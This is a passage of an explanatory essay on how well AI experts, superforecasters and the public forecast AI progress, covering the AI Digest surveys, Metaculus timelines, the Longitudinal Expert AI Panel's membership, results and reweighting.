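Part of Steinhardt's advantage on MMLU came from knowing what existing systems could do. The record holder, Chinchilla, averaged 54.9% on the scientific and technical subjects, which make up 19 of the test's 57. Another existing model, Minerva, scored 75.0% on them. A system that combined the strengths of the two would gain (75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57 = 6.7 points and reach 74.2%, which was higher than Hypermind's median forecast for a year later. Steinhardt pointed this out publicly a month before Hypermind's forecasts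 closed, so forecasters who knew no machine learning could have read the argument.

Steinhardt also ranked the 2022 tournament's AI experts below himself and Metaculus but above its superforecasters, with Hypermind last. The tournament had asked about 2024, so he judged its forecasts partly against Metaculus's forecasts for that year. The tournament's final scores later confirmed that the experts had done better than the superforecasters on both tests.

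But Steinhardt is only one expert, and he chose to compete on two questions he had written himself, so his success doesn't show that a typical machine-learning researcher would have beaten Hypermind. He attributes the improvement in expert forecasts between the rounds partly to effort, because the later forecasts were considered probabilities rather than casual remarks.

### The AI Digest surveys

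By the end of 2024, people who followed AI closely could extrapolate from several years of rapid benchmark progress. AI Digest, a site that explains AI progress, ran a survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 asking for forecasts for the end of 2025. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) report in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that they reached 421 respondents through Twitter, a mailing list and their own networks.

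According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, 73% of this unusual group reported professional or academic experience in AI, though most of them had five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction.

| Indicator | Median forecast | Result | Share of 80% ranges containing the result |
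|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
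| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

Respondents' ranges were well calibrated on the benchmarks, where an average of 81% contained the result, but too narrow on revenue and public concern, where an average of 65% did. Only about a third of respondents gave ranges. Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% after publication, and the share in the table may be based on the earlier figure.

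The forecasts for Cybench, OSWorld and revenue were clearly too low, while those for SWE-bench Verified and public concern were too high. Faulty tests may explain part of the SWE-bench overestimate. OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems in February 2026 and found that at least 59.4% of those audited, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions.

The median forecast for FrontierMath came within one point of the result because two opposite errors offset each other. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported that it had raised the best score from 2% to about 25%. The median of the forecasts made before the announcement was roughly 30 points too low, and the median of those made afterwards was about 10 points too high. The two groups of respondents differed in what they knew rather than in profession, but their forecasts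 fell on either side of the result, as organisers hope a broader panel's will.

The survey gave everyone the same outdated revenue figure to start from. It put the three companies' combined annualized revenue at $4.7 billion, using an OpenAI figure from August 2024, but the total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth of about 3.4 times. The same growth from the year-end figure would have given $21.8 billion, so the outdated starting point explains about 40% of the miss. Actual growth from the year-end figure was about 4.8 times.

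The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave probabilities of 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Epoch AI counts all three as having happened, which gives an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% to every question. Binksmith and colleagues had expected the weapons question to have no clear answer, because OpenAI changed its rating system in April 2025. Without that question, the score is 0.14.

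AI Digest asked about experience partly to compare AI experts with other respondents. Epoch AI's analysis compares respondents' accuracy only by when they expected HLMI, so it doesn't show whether professional background mattered. Respondents who expected HLMI after 2030 forecast the benchmarks slightly more accurately than those who expected it sooner, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.39). As in the 2022 tournament, short-run accuracy was little help in deciding whose long-run forecasts to trust.

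AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* invited people to a second survey, on benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI helps people with their work. The survey closed on 25 January 2026, and its questions run to the end of the year. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, published separate forecasts in January 2026. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she writes that her predictions for software engineering already seemed much too conservative less than two months later.

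### Biologists and superforecasters on AI-enabled epidemics

Most of the AI Digest respondents were interested in AI. For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute instead recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. It asked them how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how various AI capabilities would change that probability.

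One of those capabilities was matching a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix problems in practical laboratory work. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, the test has 322 multiple-choice questions developed with 57 virologists. The median expert put the annual risk of such an epidemic at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI matched the team.

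Most participants did not expect AI to reach this level until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 did so in April 2025. According to *AI and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds*, o3 also outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities. Both biologists and superforecasters had expected slower progress, so averaging the two groups' forecasts could not have corrected the error. The medians don't show how many participants' individual ranges included 2025.

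The error also affects the risk estimate. The experts estimated 0.3% when they thought the condition for the higher figure, 1.5%, was probably years away. By their own reasoning, the estimate should have risen towards 1.5% once the condition was met. The outcome in 2028 will hardly show which figure was better, because the chance of a year without such an epidemic is 99.7% under the first and 98.5% under the second.

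The research organisation Active Site ran a randomized trial in mid-2025 to test whether access to language models improved people's performance in a laboratory, a different question from whether the models score well on tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that superforecasters predicted the results more accurately than biosecurity or virology experts. Most forecasters then slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of an epidemic, which suggests that AI had helped less than they expected.

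Together, the two studies show errors in opposite directions on closely related questions. Biologists and superforecasters underestimated how quickly models would score highly on a virology test, but seem to have overestimated how much the models would help in practice. Knowing virology did not give the experts an advantage on the second question, perhaps because the answer depended on how untrained people use AI.

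### Metaculus and open entry

Metaculus does not select its forecasters, so its expert base is whoever chooses to answer. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that people who forecast AI on the platform seem unusually interested in the subject.

The review follows a question about when the first general AI system will arrive. The system must meet four conditions, which include robotic skills but not the ability to work independently on long tasks. In 2020, the median forecast was about 2070, 50 years away. By December 2024, it was 2031, with a 25% chance by 2027. In late July 2026, Metaculus's own list of questions showed October 2032. A separate question with easier conditions, about "weakly general AI", had a median of August 2028 at that time.

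The expected wait was therefore about six years in both December 2024 and July 2026, although AI advanced a great deal in between. The number of forecasters rose from over 1,000 to about 1,900 over that period, so the forecast date could have moved because different people were answering rather than because anyone changed their mind.

Self-selection can greatly change a group's forecast date for general AI. In the 2022 tournament, 33 superforecasters answered a question with the same definition, and their median forecast did not reach a 25% chance until the late 2040s. Samotsvety, whose members follow AI closely, gave about a 28% chance by 2030 when they answered in 2023. The release of ChatGPT between the two forecasts explains some of the gap. But both groups had strong forecasting records, so adding good forecasters to a panel could move its date earlier or later, depending on how interested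 they are in AI.

Metaculus also shows people the community's forecast, which makes their answers less independent. Steinhardt's reasoning about MATH in 2022 led him to a median of 71%, but he moved it to 73% after seeing that the Metaculus forecast was 74%. The result was 69.6%, so the adjustment raised his error from 1.4 points to 3.4. Because he adjusted toward Metaculus, their agreement is also weaker evidence than agreement between two independent forecasts would have been.

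If everyone adjusted as much as Steinhardt did, someone whose own reasoning put general AI nine years earlier than the crowd's forecast would enter a date only three years earlier. New members would add less information, and the forecasts would cluster more tightly than people's private opinions. Information also spreads between contests. At least one participant in the 2022 tournament cited Steinhardt's first results as a warning not to underestimate progress on MATH.

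Copying the crowd can still make an individual forecast more accurate. Hypermind's forecasters would have predicted 2023 MMLU scores much more accurately if they had copied Metaculus's forecasts.

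## A panel of four professions: the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute started a panel of selected members, unlike Metaculus, which anyone can join. It drew up lists of people in four professions and began sending a new survey roughly every month to those who joined. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe the panel, known as LEAP, and its first three rounds of questions. They call LEAP the first survey to cover all four professions' views on AI comprehensively enough to compare their forecasts and, later, their accuracy.

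### Members, questions and pay

The institute wanted to survey the specialists policymakers would be most likely to consult about AI. It reports that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys. It also asked superforecasters and members of the public the same questions.

| Group | Members | Where the institute looked for them |
|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 76 | Highly cited AI authors and authors of top-rated conference papers |
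| AI industry staff | 76 | Contributors to leading models and staff of heavily funded AI companies |
| Economists | 68 | Authors on AI and technology, conferences on AI, and a standing panel of American economists |
| Policy researchers | 119 | Think tanks and institutes that work on AI |
| Superforecasters | 60 | The list kept by the company Good Judgment |
| Public | About 1,400 | Mostly people who had worked hard in the institute's earlier studies |

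Each survey has five or six questions, with background information and past data. When a question concerns a quantity, members usually give their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. For example, the experts' median answers for the share of American working hours that generative AI would assist in 2030 were 9%, 18% and 28%, which implies a one-in-four chance of 9% or less and a one-in-four chance of more than 28%. These ranges will eventually let the institute check the experts' calibration as well as their central guesses.

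Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys, superforecasters $1,000, and members of the public $8 per survey. The institute also awards prizes for accuracy, using scoring rules that reward honest reporting, and for the best written explanations. The median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each survey, about twice as long as the median expert.

LEAP will run for at least three years and repeat some of its questions. Because the institute knows who gave each answer, it can tell whether a forecast shifted because experts changed their minds or because different experts responded, which is hard to do with Metaculus's published median. Some members drop out, though, and the number of experts completing a survey fell by 23% between the first and second rounds and by another 4% in the third. The institute weights the experts' answers to correct for who accepted its invitations, but this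 barely changes the results.

### Four professions with almost the same forecasts

For fourteen questions in the first three rounds, it was clear whether a higher or a lower answer meant faster AI progress. Most covered several years and percentiles, which gave 68 forecasts in all. Four professions make six pairs, so Murphy and colleagues could make 408 comparisons. Only 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference at the 5% level.

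Chance alone would produce about 20 significant results. If the comparisons were independent, 32 or more would occur only about 1% of the time. But they are far from independent, because the same people forecast the same benchmark for 2027 and 2030, and someone who is optimistic about one date will usually be optimistic about the other. There may be small real differences between the professions, but there is no sign of the familiar contrast between sceptical economists and enthusiastic AI company staff.

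The groups are too small to rule out moderate differences. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), 63 computer scientists and 60 economists answered the second survey. To compare two groups, the institute pairs every member of one with every member of the other, then takes the share of pairs in which the first person's forecast is higher and subtracts the share in which it is lower. With groups this size, the difference has to reach about 0.2 to be statistically significant. A true difference of 0.1 would mean that, if there were no ties, computer scientists gave the higher forecast in 55% of pairs. The test would detect a difference that small only about 15% of the time.

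The four professions' median forecasts nearly coincide, so the institute could have filled its panel from any one of them and published nearly the same pooled forecasts. Broadening the expert base across these professions therefore did little to improve or worsen the central forecasts.

Individual experts, on the other hand, disagree a great deal. Murphy and colleagues combine all the experts' ranges into one distribution and split its variance into two parts:

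total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of the experts' means

The first part measures how unsure each expert is, and the second measures how much the experts differ from one another. For AI-assisted working hours in 2030, the combined distribution has a standard deviation of 22 percentage points, or a variance of 484. Individual uncertainty accounts for 53% of the variance, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 16 points for a typical expert. Disagreement accounts for the other 47%, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 15 points between experts' central forecasts. Across all questions of this kind, the split is 49% uncertainty and 51% disagreement.

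Since the professions hardly differ, most of that 51% must come from disagreement among members of the same profession. On whether the world would see rapid progress by 2030, one expert wrote of a "wide consensus on the rapid evolution of AI", while another called the rapid scenario "unhinged". An organiser who wants a wide range of opinion can't rely on job titles to get it. Murphy and colleagues plan to study what explains the disagreement.

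Superforecasters differed from the experts more often than the professions differed from one another. They expected less progress in 26% of the 68 forecasts and more in 4%, with no significant difference in the rest. One of the largest gaps concerned self-driving taxis, which provided 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024. The median expert expected that share to reach 20% by the end of 2030, and the median superforecaster expected 8%. The combined forecast is 14% if the two groups are weighted equally and 18% if every person is weighted equally, because there are more than five times as many experts as superforecasters.

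The public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of the forecasts and more in 21%. One exception was the 2027 forecast of the share of sales of newly approved drugs that would come from drugs discovered with AI. The median member of the public expected 2.5% and the median expert 1.6%. For 2040, the public expected a smaller share than the experts, 15% compared with 25%. Some experts said their short-run forecasts were low because drug approval typically takes more than ten years, which many people outside the field may not know.

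A lack of forecasting skill doesn't seem to explain the public's lower expectations. Murphy and colleagues split 832 of the public participants into a more accurate half and a less accurate half, based on their earlier forecasts of subjects such as temperatures and share prices. Neither half consistently expected more progress in AI than the other.

### Outcomes so far

Most of LEAP's questions resolve in 2027, 2030 or 2040. A few forecasts about AI abilities can already be compared with events.

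| Question | Median expert | When asked | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) in 2026 | 14% | November to December 2025 | At least 33% |
| Best score on FrontierMath by the end of 2030 | 75% | Summer 2025 | 97.6% on a harder part of the test |
| Longest software task at 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | April to May 2026 | 3.1 hours in May 2026 |

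LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) is a set of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the median expert expected the best system to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. Because the forecasts were for the best score, the final result can't be lower than that. The institute concludes that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

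This was a large miss, but the test had only 15 problems, so each was worth 6.7 percentage points. The median expert's forecast was equivalent to about two correct answers, and GPT-5.2 gave five. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the four best earlier models had each solved only one problem, but together had solved three. GPT-5.2 therefore added two problems to those that AI could already solve, a smaller advance than the rise from one to five suggests.

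LEAP's question on FrontierMath covers the first three of the test's four tiers. When the institute asked it in the summer of 2025, the best score was 19%. The median expert expected 75% by the end of 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the fourth and hardest tier in September 2026. Such a system would very probably exceed 75% on the easier tiers, which would put the experts' forecast about four years too late. The comparison isn't exact, because Epoch AI, which runs the test, corrected errors in 42% of the problems in June 2026.

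The panel also forecast progress on the seven Millennium Prize Problems, of which mathematicians had solved only one by the summer of 2025. The median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve another by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Several sceptics on the panel cited AI's scores on the fourth tier of FrontierMath, which were then below 10%, but that argument no longer holds. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports that OpenAI made a claim in September 2026 about the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of the problems. Even if mathematicians accept it as a solution, the forecast for 2027 may not resolve as a yes, because the prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award, as many of the sceptics had noted.

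The third row of the table covers the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is the length of software task that a system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. When LEAP's eighth survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

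A record can only rise, so the public's forecast was already too low, and the other two will be too low if any system raises the record by 25 minutes by December. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) estimates that the 80% horizon doubles every 4.2 months. At that rate, it would pass eight hours in the autumn of 2026 and reach about 11 hours by the end of the year. The median expert expected it to reach eight hours in 2030, and the median superforecaster in 2028. However, METR has had trouble measuring the newest systems and did not consider its June 2026 figures robust, so the recorded value may lag behind what the systems can do.

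A more recent question shows how much a forecast's score can depend on the question's wording. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models. The order did not count because Anthropic had already released the models, so someone who had predicted this intervention almost exactly would get no credit for it yet.

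None of these outcomes shows which profession forecasts best. Murphy and colleagues promise to compare the four expert groups' accuracy as questions resolve, but the institute does not appear to have published that comparison yet. Because the groups' medians are so close, it may take a great many questions to detect differences in their accuracy.

### Knowledge or shared sources

People with different training may agree because they all know the same facts about AI, or because they have all read the same few reports.

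Some of LEAP's evidence suggests that the experts agreed because of what they know. The public received the same background figures and still gave different answers, so the figures alone can't have produced the experts' agreement. The experts' forecast of 75% on FrontierMath was also better than the public's 50%.

But there are also signs that the groups relied on common sources. The institute asked how much capacity very large data centres would have in 2030, using the International Energy Agency's definition and its figure of 36 gigawatts for 2024. The agency had projected between 62 and 108 gigawatts, with a midpoint of 85. The medians were 83 for the public, 86 for superforecasters and 92 for experts. The three groups could have come this close to the agency's midpoint independently, but they may have started from its projection.

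Panelists also saw the same starting estimate when they forecast AI-assisted working hours. It came from an early version of an economics paper and put the share of hours already assisted by generative AI at 2%. A later version gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. The median expert's forecast of 18% is nine times the original estimate but about 4.4 times the revised midpoint. Panelists of any profession who reasoned from growth rates therefore began with a number that may have been half the true value.

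People also seem to have shared a method for forecasting time horizons. Going from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours in December implies a doubling time of about seven months, and the superforecasters' 3.5 hours implies almost the same. METR had reported a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025, measured at 50% success, while its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at only 89 days. The two groups' medians suggest that many members projected the older, slower trend, but a mixture of very fast and very slow forecasts could give the same result.

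The four professions also overlap more than their names suggest. The institute looked for economists who write about AI and policy researchers at organisations that work on it, so most of them probably follow the same news as the computer scientists. It classifies people by their current employer, so a well-known computer scientist who has moved to an AI company counts as industry. The industry group's median citation count, among those with data, is 9,100, higher than the computer scientists' 7,100. Adding historians of technology or specialists in electricity grids, who don't follow AI for a living, would be a stronger test of broadening.

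The outcomes so far suggest that the experts share a way of projecting the future more than they share knowledge of it. They knew where AI stood when they answered, but their median forecasts of how fast it would improve were too low, or look likely to be. These three results are weak evidence, though, because they all depend on how fast the same kind of AI system improves. Questions about self-driving taxis, electricity and drug sales depend more on factories, regulators and customers, and the experts could be too optimistic there, as they were about climate technology in the 2022 tournament.

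The groups may also become less independent over time, because the institute publishes the results and members can compare their answers with other people's. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, LEAP asked respondents to rate AI's likely effect on society by 2040 on a scale devised by the writer Nate Silver. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and level 8 a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which narrowed the gap between them from 0.36 to 0.17. The two groups could have been learning from one another or reacting to the same events. The public's average rose only from 7.18 to 7.25 over the same nine months.

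### Artificial general intelligence by 2050

In the same survey, the institute asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI). Members first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree that AGI exists. They then gave the year in which they expected this to happen, assuming it happens before 2100.

The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

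- It can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical, in all sectors, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. The standard is human performance in 2025.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% probability to AGI before 2100. Assuming AGI comes, the median expert gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2039, 50% by 2050, and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% probability to AGI before 2100, with a median year of 2047 if it comes.

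The 50% chance of AGI by 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century, which experts give an 80% chance. Multiplying these medians gives an overall probability of 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% by 2050. For the overall probability to reach 50%, the conditional probability has to be 0.5/0.8 = 62.5%. That is halfway between the 50% for 2050 and the 75% for 2065, which corresponds to about 2057. These figures are approximate because the medians of the two answers need not belong to the same people.

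The LEAP date is also later than 2042, the date AI researchers gave AI Impacts for HLMI, although HLMI sounds harder to reach because it also covers physical tasks and requires machines to cost less than people. The wording may explain some of the difference, since LEAP's question covers every non-physical occupation, and AI Impacts found that respondents give far later dates when asked about occupations than about tasks. LEAP's date also depends on when panelists agree the system exists, which could be some years after it is built.

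The superforecasters gave an earlier date than the experts, whereas in the 2022 tournament they expected slower AI progress than the specialists did. The three-year gap means little because the median expert's middle range runs from 2039 to 2065. But superforecasters also expected AI to handle eight-hour tasks two years earlier than the experts did. If an organiser had used the 2022 results as a reason to move superforecasters' AI dates earlier, the same adjustment in 2026 would have widened the gap between the groups.

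Superforecasters were not consistently less worried about harm, either. In the ninth survey, they gave a 70% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Experts gave 62% and the public 35%.

### A share of panelists reported as a probability

LEAP's first survey described three states AI might reach by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant but does not transform society. In the rapid one, it writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompetes any human software engineer, develops new cures for cancer on its own and does years of research in days or weeks. The moderate scenario lies between them. On average, experts answered 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, leaving 49% for moderate.

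The white paper first reported these figures as probabilities, saying that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance. But the question had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the state of AI. Because no data series can settle whether progress was rapid, the institute planned to use the panel's own later judgement as the outcome.

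The two quantities can be very different. Someone who is certain that progress will be moderate might still expect 20% of panelists to call it rapid, since experts disagree about almost everything else. That person should answer 20%, although they think rapid progress has no chance of happening. More generally, let p be the probability of rapid progress, a the share of panelists who would choose "rapid" if it happened, and c the share who would choose it if it didn't. The expected share is then

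pa + (1 − p)c

Different values of p can make this equal 23%, depending on a and c. If a is 95% and c is 20%, then p is 4%. If a is 70% and c is 2%, then p is about 31%. Someone who answers 23% could therefore think rapid progress very unlikely or give it almost a one-in-three chance.

The Forecasting Research Institute later revised both the white paper and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. A commenter under the announcement thanks the institute for the change and points readers to the blogger titotal's full account of the error.

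Comparisons between groups are affected less, because everyone answered the same question. The public's average for the rapid scenario was 26%, three points above the experts'. But both groups were predicting what LEAP panelists would say, and members of the public may know little about how experts judge such things. The gap is therefore poor evidence that the public expects faster progress, especially as the public's answers to most of the other questions were lower than the experts'.

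The distinction also matters for later surveys, which ask members to forecast harm separately for each scenario. The median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Combining such figures into one forecast requires the probability of each scenario, not a predicted share of panelists.

Another dispute concerns the institute's summaries. *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), by Good Judgment, the company that maintains the list of superforecasters, criticizes a blog post on LEAP's fifth survey. The survey asked when AI would beat superforecasters at forecasting, and Good Judgment argues that the full report's findings differ greatly from the post's account. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but readers would still do well to check the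 exact question before using a LEAP figure.

### Economists and AI specialists on economic growth

A separate study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), tests a broader expert base on a subject where economists should have the most to add. Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago who also works on LEAP, led the team. The participants were 69 economists, 52 AI specialists (27 from industry and 25 from policy), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public, according to *How fast is AI going to develop?*, a Klement on Investing newsletter article about the results.

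The groups broadly agreed on how fast AI would develop up to 2030, though AI specialists and the public gave somewhat more weight to rapid progress, and superforecasters leaned towards slower progress. In LEAP, too, profession made little difference to forecasts of AI's abilities.

The panel disagreed most about what rapid AI progress would do to the economy. All four groups expected essentially no extra growth if progress is slow, and only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year from AI if it is moderate. For rapid progress, Klement on Investing describes enormous disagreement within the groups, between people who expect AI to dominate the economy and people who expect a limited effect even then. The groups' typical forecasts also differed, with only the AI industry specialists expecting growth of more than 4% a year.

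The newsletter attributes the specialists' optimism partly to self-interest, since people who work in AI benefit if others expect a boom. The specialists might also know more about what very capable systems could do, while economists may have a better sense of what would hold growth back. One LEAP panelist illustrated such limits with shipping. If world trade grows sharply, congestion in the Suez or Panama Canal becomes far more costly. Similarly, when AI speeds up most of the steps in producing something, the steps it can't speed up limit total output. Nobody has observed an economy with AI of this kind, so neither group can cite an outcome as evidence.

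Asking about each scenario separately revealed the disagreement. In an invented example, economists and AI specialists both give rapid progress a 20% chance and agree about growth in every other case. If progress is rapid, the economists expect growth of 3.5% a year and the specialists 5%. Their overall growth forecasts then differ by only 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3 percentage points. An organiser who asked for a single growth figure would see near agreement, and would learn about the larger gap only if AI progress turned out to be rapid.

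## Who accepts the invitation, and what reweighting can repair

People in LEAP's four professions gave nearly the same forecasts, but that result covers only those who joined the panel and kept answering. A broad panel can still be skewed by who was on the organisers' list of possible invitees (the sampling frame), who accepted and who later dropped out. Non-response bias arises when the people who answer hold different views from those who don't.

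### The people on the list

The rules Murphy and colleagues used to find experts in each profession all favoured some kinds of people. They found most of the computer scientists through citations of papers on a list of AI topics. The list included machine learning for mineral prospecting and for forecasting solar radiation, so a highly cited specialist in either could qualify as an AI expert. They chose policy researchers at random, up to five from each of 62 think tanks, or groups within think tanks, that work on AI. A small institute could therefore have as many places as a large one.

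The industry list depended on whose contact details the researchers could find. They wanted 550 technical staff from heavily funded AI companies but could identify only 370. Their database had no contact details for three of the ten companies that had raised the most money.

They later expanded all four lists to recruit enough members. The table sorts people by how the institute found them.

| Profession | First list | Expanded list | Completed a survey | Share of expanded list |
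|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 454 | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Economics | 391 | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| Industry | 561 | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| Policy | 367 | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |

Policy researchers were about three times as likely to take part as industry staff. Only 7% of the people on the expanded lists took part, compared with 60 of the 67 superforecasters the institute invited. LEAP therefore compares a small, self-selected fraction of the listed experts with nearly all of the invited superforecasters.

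The institute also sent more invitations to think tanks where few people had replied. This added members from those think tanks, but they too were people willing to answer, so the panel may not represent their colleagues any better.

### Affiliation and referrals

People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of those invited and 28% of respondents. Staff of leading AI laboratories made up 18% of those invited and 8% of respondents. If these shares came from a single list, people with ties to effective altruism would have responded about 2.4 times as often as everyone else, and laboratory staff about 0.4 times as often.

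The institute's definition of affiliation with effective altruism is deliberately wide. It covers anyone who publicly endorses the movement or describes themselves as close to it, anyone who has received funding connected with it or whose employer has, and anyone whose work focuses on AI safety or catastrophic risks. A safety researcher who dislikes effective altruism therefore counts as affiliated, as does an economist whose think tank once accepted a grant. Murphy and colleagues describe the result as an upper bound.

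Some of the doubling from 14% to 28% may be due to measurement. The institute could learn more about people who enrolled than about people who ignored the invitation, so it may have missed private sympathies in the second group.

Referrals may also have contributed. The institute let invitees recommend others, which produced 172 more invitations. To limit clustering, it asked each person to name two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with. Recommended people had to qualify for one of the other lists or have more than 1,000 academic citations (300 for doctoral students and postgraduate researchers). These conditions excluded only seven people who had enrolled. Asking for people who disagree is sensible, but invitees can name only people they have heard of, and many names on both sides will probably come from a well-connected community.

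### Who dropped out

Most of LEAP's drop-out came between the first and second rounds. In the smaller decline before the third round, the number of policy researchers fell by 7.2%, industry staff by 5.3%, computer scientists by 4.7% and economists by 1.7%. About 60 economists and 60 computer scientists were answering, so their declines amount to a net loss of one economist and three computer scientists, too few to show a pattern.

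The first decline was large enough to change the panel's composition. In a hypothetical example, 90% of affiliated members return for the second round but only 72% of the others do. The panel loses 23% of its members, as LEAP did, and the affiliated share rises from 28% to about 33%. Any difference between the two rounds' average forecasts would then partly reflect who had left.

### Raking, step by step

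Reweighting counts some answers more heavily than others so that the respondents resemble the people on the list. LEAP uses raking, the most common method in opinion polling, on eight traits: experience, age, affiliation with effective altruism, gender, continent, education, employment at a leading laboratory, and profession.

Reweighting by affiliation alone gives each respondent a weight equal to their group's share of the list divided by its share of the respondents. Affiliated respondents get 14/28 = 0.5, and the rest get 86/72 = 1.19. In an invented example, if affiliated respondents gave an event a 40% chance on average and the others gave it 20%, the unweighted mean would be 0.28 × 40 + 0.72 × 20 = 25.6%, and the weighted mean would be 0.14 × 40 + 0.86 × 20 = 22.8%.

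With a second trait, correcting one share changes the other, so the procedure has to alternate between them. Suppose 100 respondents have the shares that LEAP reports, and four of the eight laboratory staff are affiliated.

| Group (invented overlap) | People | Weight after affiliation step | Weight after laboratory step | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliated, at a laboratory | 4 | 0.50 | 1.33 | 1.19 |
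| Affiliated, elsewhere | 24 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Not affiliated, at a laboratory | 4 | 1.19 | 3.17 | 3.31 |
| Not affiliated, elsewhere | 68 | 1.19 | 1.05 | 1.07 |

The first step lowers the affiliated share to 14% but leaves laboratory staff at 6.8%. The second raises laboratory staff to 18%, which pushes the affiliated share back up to 15.9%. Repeating the two steps a few times brings both shares to their targets.

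In this example, four people carry 13% of the panel's total weight, and each counts more than eight times as much as an affiliated member who works elsewhere. Unequal weights also make an average less precise. By a standard approximation, averaging these 100 weighted answers is about as precise as averaging 76 equally weighted ones.

The actual weights did not match the targets exactly. After weighting, affiliated people made up 12% of the first round's respondents and laboratory staff 16%.

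### What unchanged results can show

Reweighting left LEAP's headline results unchanged. Murphy and colleagues measured the change in each median forecast in standard deviations of the experts' forecasts. The typical change was zero in all three rounds, and the largest was 0.38 standard deviations. Experts' central forecasts of AI-assisted working hours had a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. On a question with that much disagreement, a change that large would be nearly six points, so reweighting can matter for a single forecast, though it rarely does.

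The mean can be this stable even if affiliated members disagree with everyone else, because halving their share from 28% to 14% changes it by only 14% of the gap between the two groups. Even a substantial gap of half a standard deviation would move the mean by just 0.07 standard deviations. Corrections can also cancel each other out. In the 40% and 20% example, giving affiliated members less weight lowers the mean by 2.8 points. If laboratory staff gave forecasts 28 points above the rest, increasing their share by 10 percentage points would raise the mean by the same amount.

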